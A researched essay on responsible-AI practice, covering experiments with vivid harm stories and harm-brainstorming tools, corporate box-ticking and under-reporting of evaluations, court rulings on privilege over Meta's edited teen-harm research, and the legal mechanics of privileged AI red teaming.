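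The researchers had GPT-4o write 120 stories of each kind for 15 AI products and then judge whether each story had the desired qualities.

| Share of stories judged to be | Sticky stories | Ordinary stories |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 99% | 68% |
| Surprising | 78% | 35% |
| Concrete | 100% | 2% |
| Relevant | 89% | 98% |

A model grading its own work is a weak test, so a researcher also rated 30 stories by hand. The researcher's ratings closely matched the model's except on severity, where the model had scored the ordinary stories too high. The true gap in severity is therefore probably wider than the table suggests. The perfect score for concreteness is less informative, because the process sent stories back for revision up to three times if a model found them too vague.

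Relevance fell because some of the stories were too dramatic to relate to. A newer model than GPT-4o might reduce the problem, but choosing the most severe stories will always favour the far-fetched ones to some extent.

### The experiment with 29 practitioners

People who find responsible AI tiresome rarely volunteer for studies about it, so the researchers advertised theirs as a study of machine-learning evaluation. They received 291 replies and screened out those that appeared fraudulent or came from people with a strong interest in responsible AI. They got usable results from 29 people, five of whom turned out to be champions of responsible AI despite the screening.

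Each participant assessed a project of their own, using a tool modelled on the fairness section of Microsoft's form. Everyone first worked on one fairness goal without any stories, then on another with two stories. One goal concerned the fair allocation of resources and opportunities, and the other, output that stereotypes, demeans or erases groups of people. The researchers varied which goal came first. Some participants received sticky stories, and the others received ordinary stories of similar length, which the model had written from a single plain request.

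| Average per person | Ordinary-story group | Sticky-story group |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, no stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

On the second task, the sticky-story group spent twice as long as the other group and found about four and a half times as many new categories of harm. Both differences remained after the researchers allowed for experience, prior attitudes and the order of the goals. If the type of story made no difference, a gap in time this large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 experiments, and a gap in new categories this large in about 1 in 5,000. The researchers claim a tenfold difference in time in their introduction, which is far more than their results support.

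People who would later see sticky stories finished the first task faster than the others, which exaggerates the tripling of their time. The gap between the groups on the second task remains after adjusting for this. Time spent reading the stories explains little of the gap, since two stories come to about 350 words, although participants could ask for more and one spent 31 minutes on five of them.

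Even with sticky stories, people listed an average of only 2.3 harms for a project of their own. More encouragingly, of the six people who left the harms section blank in the first task, all five who then read sticky stories added harms in the second. The one who read ordinary stories did not.

The researchers also tracked changes in attitude. They classed two participants as openly dismissive of responsible AI. Another six were indifferent and called it important but did little about it. Seven followed procedures because their employer enforced them, and nine knew little but wanted to learn. The remaining five were the champions, who did about equally well with either kind of story.

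One of the two dismissive participants, who worked on code generation, spent two minutes on the first task and recorded no harms. This participant first found the sticky stories "hypothetically possible, but very implausible", but later conceded that a model could handle code written by non-English speakers badly. By contrast, an indifferent participant with ordinary stories picked the most relevant one and asked, "So can I just copy and paste it."

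Two months later the researchers emailed 25 participants, and nine replied. The six from the sticky-story group described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection, and one said their team had rewritten its terms and conditions to spell out safeguards. The three from the other group reported little or no change. Nine replies are too few to support a conclusion, and people who had changed something were probably more willing to answer.

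### From the exercise to the company's files

Everyone did the task without stories first, so any improvement over that task could partly reflect practice. Comparing the two groups avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether any effect would last once the stories were no longer new. An employee who reads two invented disasters before every release may be skimming them by the fifth release. The participants also knew that a researcher was listening, which tends to make people more thorough than they would be alone.

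The study measured success by the variety of harms and did not test whether those harms were plausible or important. Both tasks concerned fairness, and the researchers did not ask how a criminal could use the product or what the worst outcome would be. The case for using sticky stories against catastrophic risk is therefore an extrapolation. It is reasonable, since a team that has never pictured a disaster is unlikely to record it, but it still needs to be tested.

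Finding a harm in a research session is also easier than recording it in a company file. The participants typed into a research tool and had no reason to expect that a lawyer or a manager with a launch deadline would read what they wrote. Some might have written less on a form that bore their name and stayed on file for years.

The remedy could even increase the legal worry. A company that used the tool would have written accounts of its own product badly hurting people before any employee had judged whether they were realistic. If something like the story about Denise's mother later happened, a plaintiff's lawyer could use that story against the company. The company would need to decide beforehand how long to keep the stories, and ask staff to note why they accepted or rejected each one.

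### AHA! and Farsight

Sticky stories grew out of earlier tools with the same purpose. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) presented a system that takes a description of a planned AI product and generates examples of harm to different people by combining common ways AI misbehaves with the groups the product could affect. Its developers tested it through interviews with responsible-AI researchers, who are champions almost by definition, so the results give little idea of how a reluctant engineer would respond.

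*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that works inside the software where people write prompts for a language model. An alert symbol warns of possible risks. Clicking on it brings up news reports of related AI incidents. It also shows possible uses, affected people and harms, which a model generates and the user can edit. The researchers consulted ten Google employees about the design. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms while writing prompts, but none of the other six did.

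They then ran an experiment with 42 people at Google. Participants listed the possible harms of an email summariser on their own, practised on another product with help, and then listed the harms of an article summariser on their own. Those who had practised with Farsight found 2.42 more harms than before, and those who had used a simpler version found 3.00 more. A comparison group, which practised with a written guide that included Microsoft's advice on harm modelling, found 0.14 fewer, effectively no change. This was a harder test than the one for sticky stories, because participants no longer had the tool when they made their final list.

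The result for the written guide fits what Nahar and colleagues saw in their organisation, although only 14 people used the guide. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) reports more positive evidence on forms. Classroom teams completed one of three prominent forms for an imaginary video chatbot, and the researchers concluded that such forms can help people imagine harms and ways to reduce them. Those teams had no product to launch, which may explain much of the difference.

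Farsight helped people find more harms, but those harms were not more likely or more severe on average. The second result is shaky, because the seven people who rated the harms, all of whom had experience with responsible AI, hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If they could not agree on how likely or severe a harm was, a product team's scores in a risk matrix deserve little trust.

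Newer tools cover more than fairness. The tool in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) suggests risks on a shared online whiteboard, and its categories include malicious uses. Its instructions to the model describe "Creates bias in the system" as too vague and require details of how the harm would happen.

### Why box-ticking persists

Lack of interest is only one cause of empty paperwork. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies and found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI since 2019. Companies had created specialist jobs, made fairness testing more routine and adopted tools that few practitioners had heard of before. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they described a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

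Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Teams were short of staff and had to fit their testing into timelines and budgets that model developers or product feature teams had set. Leaders resisted work that would cost money or delay a launch, and start-ups had even fewer resources for it. Practitioners who feared box-ticking often blamed these shortages.

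Many practitioners in the review wanted to do the work but lacked the time, whereas the data scientists whom Nahar's team observed had help available and did not want it. Stories may help with unwillingness, but they won't do much about a lack of time, because building a safeguard can take weeks that aren't in the schedule.

Interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom, reported in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025), point to the same pressure. All worked at organisations that already relied on AI. Thirteen described a rush to introduce it without properly considering or reducing the risks. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and six said they lacked the time or resources to test for bias and reduce it. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks and did not include machine-learning engineers, so these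 complaints are familiar to some practitioners, but the counts don't measure how common they are across the industry.

Of the studies in the review, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the sticky-story experiment is unusual despite its size. No independent team appears to have repeated it. Three of its researchers also worked on the review, so the two sources are not fully independent. According to the review, there is little research on this work inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

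Regulation was one of the strongest influences on companies in the review. Practitioners used existing and expected laws to persuade managers to pay for the work, and European staff were consistently more aware of regulation, often because of the EU's data protection law. Even the prospect of a law led some companies to write policies and hire specialists.

But a law can also lead to more box-ticking. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company creates the required committees and documents without changing what it builds. They cite earlier research showing that American employers responded to anti-discrimination law this way, and that courts treated the new procedures as evidence of diligence. They recommend that regulators require companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found.

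The experiment illustrates, on a small scale, what compulsion can achieve. The seven participants classed as followers worked for employers that already enforced such procedures. Those who saw ordinary stories listed superficial harms, and one asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?" Those who saw sticky stories thought harder and began to connect the stories to gaps in their own work. A rule would probably have made the reluctant developer fill in her template, but she would still have needed a reason to think about it.

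### When people know about a harm and do not report it

Some companies know about a harm and still say nothing in public. Anka Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, including five at for-profit companies. One company employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person said that, given the political climate, bias is "something we downplay."

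The published record fits these accounts. Meta reported its bias evaluations in detail for its early language models, including Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The researchers saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Across the industry, reporting on environmental impacts fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although companies had already shown they could measure them.

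Concern for reputation can also encourage companies to look for harms. Interviewees said that developers test heavily for offensive output because business customers worry about it and corporate risk management already covers it. Customers can see an offensive reply and complain, but nobody outside the company can measure the energy used to train a model, or check the conditions of the workers who label its data, unless the company discloses something. Fear of embarrassment therefore encourages companies to work on visible harms while staying silent about hidden ones.

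There is less evidence about legal fears. The researchers conclude that reporting is weak where bad results could bring reputational or regulatory trouble, but the interviewees they quote talk about reputation, regulators and business priorities more than about lawsuits. Some gaps also have an innocent explanation, as interviewees said that good methods for measuring many social impacts do not exist and that designing them takes a great deal of time.

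Some results appear only after customers have chosen a model without them. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing it, and the developers' later reports tended to be fuller than those they issued at launch.

The employee who spoke of downplaying bias already knew about the problem, so a vivid story would not have changed much. For cases like this, the researchers propose standard reporting templates and safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection when they report harms in good faith.

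## Meta's research on teenagers in court

Lawsuits over teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook have revealed how Meta handled unwelcome findings from its own research, which people outside a company rarely see. The cases are about social media rather than AI, but the court record shows in detail what can happen when a technology company studies the harm its products do and its lawyers intervene. An AI company whose lawyers edit an impact assessment could face the same legal questions.

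*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) traces the states' main lawsuit to newspaper reports in 2021 that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health and body image. The reports drew on internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. Families and school districts also sued. Since October 2022, one federal court in California has handled many of these cases together. In October 2023, the District of Columbia brought its own suit under its consumer protection law.

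### Four documents about lawyers' advice

Between March and August 2025, the District's lawyers told Meta that four documents it had handed over in discovery seemed to contain legal advice. Meta took them back, claiming attorney-client privilege. The District then asked Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court to rule that the privilege did not apply.

The documents are messages in which Meta researchers pass on what the company's lawyers had told them. They date from 12 November 2022 to 7 July 2023, after the federal litigation had begun. Williams, in *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, describes their contents:

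- In Documents 1 and 2, researchers relay advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenage users were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them.
- In Document 3, researchers discuss lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, because of the risk in lawsuits.
- In Document 4, researchers recount advice about a presentation on teenagers' exposure to harmful content, which they planned to give to Meta's executives.

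Document 3 is therefore relevant to whether Meta would look for a harm at all, and the other documents are relevant to what its staff would write down and who would read it.

### Why the privilege failed in the District

Two of the District's three arguments failed. One was about Meta's privilege log, the list describing each document a party withholds so that the other side can test the claim of privilege. Williams considered the log insufficient, but she had read the documents herself and both sides accepted that they generally contained privileged material, so she declined to strip the privilege over the log's flaws.

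The District also argued that Meta had waived the privilege through its own statements. In an October 2021 interview, the company's president of global affairs had denied that Meta commissioned research and then brushed it "under the carpet". According to the District, some of the researchers had also given sworn testimony that contradicted their messages. Williams replied that a company waives privilege by revealing the advice itself, and neither the interview nor the testimony had revealed any. Under this rule, a company can publicly deny burying research while withholding its lawyers' advice about that research. But if such statements waived privilege, executives could hardly discuss any subject on which the company had consulted a lawyer.

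Williams accepted the District's argument that the crime-fraud exception applied. In the District, the exception also covers "other misconduct" that is fundamentally at odds with a fair contest between two sides in court. The District had to show probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that Meta had sought its lawyers' help with such misconduct and used their advice. Williams cited the timing and the lawyers' instructions, which included the words "remove", "block" and "limit". She concluded that the lawyers had advised researchers to change their work to limit Meta's liability while a related case was under way. On 23 October 2025 she gave Meta seven days to produce the documents.

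In a footnote, Williams limited this finding to probable cause. She was not asked to decide whether Meta had in fact acted on advice to commit a crime, fraud or misconduct.

Meta asked Williams to reconsider her order. The District opposed this, and MLex's *DC opposes Meta motion to reconsider order* (2025) quotes its argument that "the cat is out of the bag". Williams refused on 5 January 2026. Curley's *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (2026) reports her saying that the company could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages. She also gave a second reason, that the messages were direct evidence of consumer fraud, whereas her first order had been about obscuring the facts in a lawsuit.

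### The same documents in California

A week later, a federal magistrate judge in California handling evidence disputes in the combined federal cases reached the opposite result on the same four documents. He agreed that privilege should not protect a lawyer who tells a client to destroy evidence or alter it irreversibly, but he found that Meta still had the earlier versions, so nothing had been lost. The lawyer Michael Berman reviews the judge's reasoning on each document in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (2026). Spoliation means destroying or altering evidence.

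Documents 1 and 2 concerned the proposal for a study called MYST. Staff had discussed changing the proposal's wording, but one employee wrote that it was "ultimately" left unchanged, and Meta had produced seven versions of the study. Document 3 was about redesigning the same study, and the judge found that its disputed messages contained no instruction to alter evidence. The lawyers' changes to the slides in Document 4 were made, but Meta had kept the earlier version.

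The judge ordered Meta to hand over the earlier versions, so that the states could compare the drafts and tell a jury what had changed without reading the advice. He also let the states ask again if the earlier versions turned out not to exist, because his ruling would then lose its basis. The states did ask again. According to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026), Magistrate Judge Peter Kang again refused in May to apply the exception, but ordered Meta to produce the original slide deck.

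A California state court ruled for Meta on 15 January. It held that lawyers' advice about what research to do next, how to characterise it and whether to publish it stays privileged, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. Meta's opponents could still comment on the research itself and point out that the company had not published it.

The courts disagreed partly because they applied different law and had different evidence. Williams took a broad view of misconduct, while the California judges looked for destroyed or concealed evidence. Some courts also require the party challenging the privilege to show that misconduct is more likely than not, a higher standard than probable cause. In California, Meta's employees swore that its lawyers had never told them to delete or alter research data, results or conclusions. Williams declined to consider such statements.

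The California test doesn't help when a lawyer persuades a company not to run a study, because the judge has no drafts to compare. The state court's ruling expressly protects advice about the direction of future research. A company that wanted to avoid learning about risks could follow such advice and still comply fully with its duty to preserve evidence.

Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals for mandamus, an exceptional order by which a higher court corrects a lower one in the middle of a case. The court refused on 16 July 2026. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the court's explanation that Meta could win only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that it had used legal advice to further a fraud. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had backed Meta, describes the outcome as a finding of no clear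 and indisputable error. The decision left Williams's orders standing but did not endorse her reasoning.

### Legal advice or business advice

In August 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was presiding over the states' federal trial in Oakland, California, asked whether the lawyers had been giving legal advice in the first place, whereas Williams had assumed that the messages were privileged and then looked for an exception.

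The issue arose over Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher whom the states expected to testify that in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that on 21 August Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude all such testimony. "Lawyers who give business advice cannot shield business advice even when it involves risk," she said. Federal courts in California look at the main purpose of a communication to decide whether it is privileged, and in her view a lawyer commenting on ongoing research is mainly helping to run the business.

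The judge did side with Meta on one exhibit, which she protected because she found it was entirely a lawyer's legal opinion. She said she would decide about other communications one at a time. She also doubted whether Sattizahn's evidence was relevant, since he had studied virtual reality and the case was about social media. But even where legal advice was privileged, a witness could describe the research as it stood before the lawyers changed it.

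Four days later, during the trial, she applied the same distinction to a chat from 7 July 2023 and overruled the magistrate. This is almost certainly the conversation in Document 4, because the date and subject match. According to MLex (2026), members of Instagram's well-being team were preparing slides for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Max Eulenstein, its head of product. One lawyer began editing the slides, and at least five more soon joined.

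The team's figures showed that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide, hate and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the adult rate. The lawyers removed figures like these. They also changed a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried about social media" to say that they "care deeply" about it. Francesco Fogu, a director of product design, wrote that the edits "could change the outcome of the discussions". A colleague guessed that the lawyers did not want a paper trail leading to executives who might have to testify. She passed on an instruction to get the deck "buttoned up" so that it would create no litigation risk for Mosseri or Eulenstein. Another colleague thought the aim was "to avoid more facebook files", a reference to the newspaper series based on Haugen's leak.

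Meta's witnesses gave a milder account. Mosseri said that he had not known about the chat, that he had never encouraged staff to bring him less information, and that legal review was meant to give executives the best information possible. Fogu testified that "worried" and "caring deeply" meant the same thing, which is hard to believe. He made a better point when he said that the team made sure to include later on anything it removed from the beginning of the deck, and that the meeting led Meta to launch Teen Accounts, a set of protections for young users, in 2024. No one can know what the executives would have done with the original slides.

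The chat resembles an AI impact assessment more closely than anything else in the record does. Researchers had found and measured a harm, and the document was on its way to the people who could act on it when the lawyers intervened. The staff said this was because the readers might have to testify.

### What advice stays private

In a hypothetical case, the voice-cloning company from the earlier example is already facing a lawsuit over fraud, and its staff are drafting an entry about criminals who imitate a finance director. The table compares how each court's reasoning would probably apply to three pieces of advice from the company's lawyer.

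| The lawyer's advice | Williams, D.C. | California rulings of January 2026 | Gonzalez Rogers | What the other side could still get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You tested three calls, so don't write that the system always fools people" | Private | Private | Possibly open, as a comment on ongoing research | Both drafts |
| "Take out the fraud figures, because the attorney general could use them" | Open, if the judge finds probable cause of misconduct | Private, if the earlier draft survives | Probably open | Both drafts, if the company kept them |
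| "Don't run the fraud test" | Possibly open | Private | Probably open | No test results, because there are none |

The last column matters most for the company's legal position. If the company keeps its drafts, as it must once it expects a lawsuit, removing the figures hides them only from its own executives. A jury may still see them, along with evidence that someone took them out.

### The case for the lawyers

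The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, argue in *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) that Williams's approach threatens ordinary legal work. They say the privilege exists to let clients talk frankly to lawyers, so that the lawyers can steer them towards obeying the law. Companies face so much regulation that they need this advice constantly, the groups argue, and they will not seek it if a judge might publish it later.

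Many of the changes lawyers request in documents are also harmless or useful. A lawyer might tell an engineer not to write "this is negligence" because the engineer is not qualified to give that legal opinion, and a plaintiff can present it as the company's own conclusion. A lawyer who asks an employee to mark a guess as a guess makes the document more accurate. All such advice makes a future lawsuit harder for the plaintiff to win. The groups argue that if "obfuscating" liability is enough to trigger the exception, almost any advice about legal risk could trigger it.

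The groups also object to Williams's second reason. They argue that if messages lose their protection because they are relevant to a fraud claim, plaintiffs can get access to a company's legal files by alleging fraud. The groups say she should have required a link between the advice and the alleged deception of the public. They warn that companies unsure of the privilege may stop consulting lawyers and censor themselves instead.

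A rule that drove lawyers away from safety research would not necessarily make it more candid. The General Motors word list shows that employees can learn to avoid plain language without a lawyer reviewing each document.

### The District's answer

The District's case rests on what the lawyers asked researchers to remove. Documents 1 and 2 describe advice to take out research showing what Meta knew about teenagers' vulnerability, not just to correct careless wording. The stated reason was that investigators could use the research, and nobody seems to have suggested that it was wrong. The District was suing Meta for misleading consumers, so what the company knew was close to the centre of the case.

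On this view, surviving drafts help only if the other side learns that they exist. The magistrate had to order Meta to produce several of them. The District was also working from messages that Meta had disclosed and then tried to take back. Without that disclosure, the states might never have known which drafts to ask for.

The District is more persuasive about removing findings, and the business groups are more persuasive about correcting words, but Williams's standard, "obfuscating" liability, could cover both. Gonzalez Rogers's approach seems more workable because it lets the jury hear how someone edited a company's research without requiring a judge to suspect the company of misconduct first. It still leaves difficult cases, since a lawyer who removes a statistic because of a pending lawsuit can plausibly claim to be giving legal advice. David Levine, a law professor quoted by Daily Journal,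 calls the line between legal and business advice a "judgment call". Meta's lawyers objected strongly to Gonzalez Rogers's ruling on the chat.

Appeal judges may never review that ruling, because on 26 August, the day after the jury saw the chat, the states announced that Meta had agreed to settle. A deal with 47 states must have taken longer than one night to negotiate, so the chat probably didn't prompt it. Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement quickly, although she raised concerns at the hearing about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

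### The 2026 verdicts

By then two juries had found against Meta. On 24 March 2026 a jury in New Mexico ordered it to pay $375 million. The jury found that Meta had misrepresented the safety of Instagram and Facebook and exposed young users to sexual exploitation and mental health harm, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, most of it for treatment services for young people, according to AP's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). A separate New Mexico case about privacy and content moderation on Facebook led to a $25 billion order in October. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports legal experts' view that Meta could well get that amount reduced.

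The second verdict came in Los Angeles on 25 March. A young woman known as K.G.M. said that using Instagram and YouTube throughout childhood had caused her anxiety and depression. Her lawyers focused on design features such as endless scrolling because US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) reports that jurors voted 10 to 2 that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users. The jury awarded $6 million. Half was compensation, according to EMARKETER's *Meta, YouTube negligence verdict challenges platform design models*, and the jury held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%.

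Internal research mattered in both trials. K.G.M.'s lawyers said that evidence of what the companies knew had swayed the jury. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both cases, said the company's internal findings seemed to contradict how it portrayed itself in public. Ordinary research that Meta had never managed to keep private was enough for the juries, without the chat about the lawyers' edits. MLex says nobody had used that chat in the earlier trials.

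Tennessee also built its case on research. When the trial opened on 27 July, the state's attorney general told jurors that Meta's employees had seen the findings of its systematic research programme, but that the public "warning never came" (Law360, *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*). In August, a former researcher told the jury that Meta had unethically suppressed and interfered with internal studies (Yuan, 2026, *Former researcher accuses Meta of suppressing findings, Tennessee jury hears*). The case ended in a settlement that included new safety rules (Hall, 2026, *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media lawsuit*).

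In the wider deal, Meta agreed to pay the 47 states $17 billion, about 8% of its 2025 revenue. It also agreed to limit children's time on its apps, stop push notifications during school hours, and strengthen age checks and parental controls. These changes probably matter more than the money. A Meta document shown at the Oakland trial, describing how the company responds to regulators, included the sentence "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine."

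The law behind the verdicts is unsettled. Meta said it would appeal both, and YouTube said it would appeal the Los Angeles one. Their best argument is Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* warns that if plaintiffs can avoid Section 230 by suing over design, the law will protect nobody, including small websites. Around mid-2026, Built In's *Is Tech Facing Its Big Tobacco Moment?* noted that no appeals court had yet decided whether Section 230 blocks such design claims. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thought higher courts might reduce or overturn the verdicts.

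### Whether the verdicts discourage research

Some observers fear that AI companies will decide not to study harm at all. CNBC's Jonathan Vanian, in an article that Currier quotes, wrote that researchers' work can become a liability, just after newer companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had invested heavily in studying their models' effects. A commentator in Key Discussions' *Meta shares drop on fears US verdicts open door to deluge* expected other companies to "never do the research in the first place", so that they could plausibly deny knowledge.

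Meta's history supports the fear. Vanian wrote that Meta began clamping down on its research teams after Haugen became a whistleblower. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) reports the plaintiffs' claim that Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects. The clampdown and the four documents all came well before the first verdict, so a leak and the prospect of lawsuits were enough to make the company cautious. The verdicts may have made it more cautious.

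The reply is that Meta got into trouble for ignoring what it found. The Los Angeles jurors decided that the companies knew of a danger and failed to warn people. This resembles the earlier numerical example, in which a company recorded a risk and did nothing about it. The documents in the Oakland trial fit this reading. In 2023 Meta's staff wrote that relying on users to opt in to safety tools had been "ineffective" at reducing problematic use. In surveys, only 33% of teenagers knew about a tool called Take a Break. Another document described keeping awareness of the tools modest as a way to "minimize ecosystem impact", which suggests the low figure was partly deliberate. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta consistently put profit before safety.

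Having no internal research would not have fully protected Meta either. New Mexico's investigators went undercover on its platforms, and outside academics also supplied evidence. They included Laura Edelson of Northeastern University and a research centre whose part in the trial is described in NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). A company with no studies of its own would have had little evidence to answer them with. Amy Mushahwar, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments*, said "You should have metrics if you have a safety program" and took the verdicts as a warning to generative AI companies that they need engineering evidence behind their policies.

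The reply is right about what the juries punished but less convincing about what companies will do, because the person who commissions a study usually can't promise that anyone will act on it. A research manager may reasonably suspect that executives will reject an expensive fix, in which case the study becomes a record of a danger the company didn't address. Verdicts like these therefore discourage research most in companies that expect to ignore the results, which is where research is most needed. A company can reduce the problem by deciding before a study starts who must respond to the findings and by when, and by recording the reasons for its decisions.

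The fear is more serious for AI than for social media because outsiders have less access. They can open an Instagram account posing as a 13-year-old and see what appears, but they can't test an AI model before its release unless the developer lets them, and they may never learn what it can do with its safeguards removed. If a developer stops looking for such dangers, nobody else may be in a position to find them in time. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* raises the same concern about companies cutting sensitive research or limiting access to their data, and argues for independent oversight. The evidence of a company pulling back comes from Meta, so for now the concern about AI companies is a forecast.

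### Lawsuits against OpenAI

Families' wrongful-death suits may be the first tests for AI companies. Several were pending against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, when Harrison Dupré (2026) asked, in *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*, whether the Los Angeles verdict was a sign of what awaited the AI industry. Section 230 would probably protect a chatbot company less than it protects Meta, because the chatbot writes the answers itself.

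Such families can use discovery to seek the kinds of records that hurt Meta. The most useful would be test results showing that a model responded badly to people in distress, staff warnings before a release, and successive drafts of the documents that executives read before approving it. If other judges follow Gonzalez Rogers, a lawyer's comments on an unfinished safety evaluation could also be disclosed. A family would still have to prove that the product caused the death, and a safety file that mentions a danger does not prove that.

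Plaintiffs in a copyright case have challenged OpenAI's claim that its reasons for deleting two training datasets are privileged. Judge Stein recounts in his February 2026 ruling that OpenAI had given "non-use" as a reason, and that its lawyers later said every reason was privileged. The plaintiffs argued that OpenAI had waived the privilege by disclosing one reason, or else that the crime-fraud exception applied. The datasets had nothing to do with safety, but a company that deletes old test results could face the same two arguments. It would be in a stronger position if its engineers had recorded an ordinary business reason at the time.

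## AI testing done under lawyers' privilege

Meta's lawyers stepped in after its researchers had planned or written up their work, but some AI companies bring lawyers in at the start. A law firm commissions or carries out red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it cause harm or break its rules. If someone later sues, the company argues that the findings are part of confidential legal advice.

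In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke acknowledged that no court had ruled directly on whether legal privilege protects AI testing. They reasoned from older cases that it probably would if the company set up the testing properly.

### Setting up a privileged test

The arrangement they recommend has five main parts:

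1. A lawyer defines a legal question, such as whether a hiring tool's scores could break discrimination law. "Is the model safe?" is too general.
2. An outside law firm runs the test itself or hires the testers. The engagement letter says that the work is meant to help the lawyers give legal advice.
3. The testers report to the lawyers, who connect each finding to a possible legal claim.
4. Only employees who need the findings to deal with the legal risk receive them, and the company keeps track of who has seen them.
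5. A different team runs the company's ordinary tests and keeps its own records.

At some firms, lawyers do much of the testing. *Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes the method of the law firm DLA Piper. Lawyers list the laws that apply to a product, then write prompts meant to provoke unlawful answers, asking the same thing in several ways, as they would with an evasive witness. They score each answer from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (critical risk). A language model generates thousands of variations on the prompts that worked, and another model, trained on the lawyers' scores, scores the answers. The product's developers receive the worst answers.

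Law firms sell this work, so they have an interest in recommending it. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025), which is labeled as attorney advertising, lists a shopping assistant and chatbots for patients and doctors among the products the firm has tested. It also announces an alliance with Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. DLA Piper doesn't promise in either paper that the results will be privileged. Eichen and colleagues, who worked at the law firm Luminos.Law, discuss privilege at length and consider testing by outside lawyers the clearest way to get it.

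### Target and Capital One

As two data breach cases show, attorney-client privilege usually depends on whether a communication's main purpose was legal advice, and work-product protection on whether the material was prepared because of expected litigation.

After a data breach at the retailer Target, the company's lawyers set up a task force to help them understand the breach and hired a team from Verizon. A different Verizon team investigated the same breach for the credit card companies. Financial institutions sued Target and demanded the task force's documents, arguing that Target would have had to investigate anyway to reassure customers and fix its weaknesses.

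In October 2015 Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Keyes of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota mostly sided with the company in *In re Target*. After reading a sample of the disputed emails, he found that the task force had worked to inform the lawyers rather than to repair the breach, when customers were already suing. For two entries in the privilege log, he added that the plaintiffs had shown no substantial need, because Target had already given them other evidence of how the breach happened, including Verizon's report for the card companies. But Target had to hand over its chief executive's updates to the board, which were about business and did not ask for legal advice.

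The plaintiffs had challenged 370 entries in Target's list of withheld documents, and Keyes ruled only on the sample he had read. Lawyers sometimes read more into this ruling. Eichen and colleagues, for example, write that the court deemed the investigation done for Target's lawyers privileged.

The bank Capital One had a weaker case because it had already arranged for the investigation it later called legal work. It had kept the cybersecurity firm Mandiant on contract since 2015, and under a January 2019 agreement Mandiant would investigate any breach and write a report. When a breach came to light that July, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. Mandiant then signed a new agreement to do the same work under the law firm's direction. Its report went first to the lawyers and later to the board, about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant.

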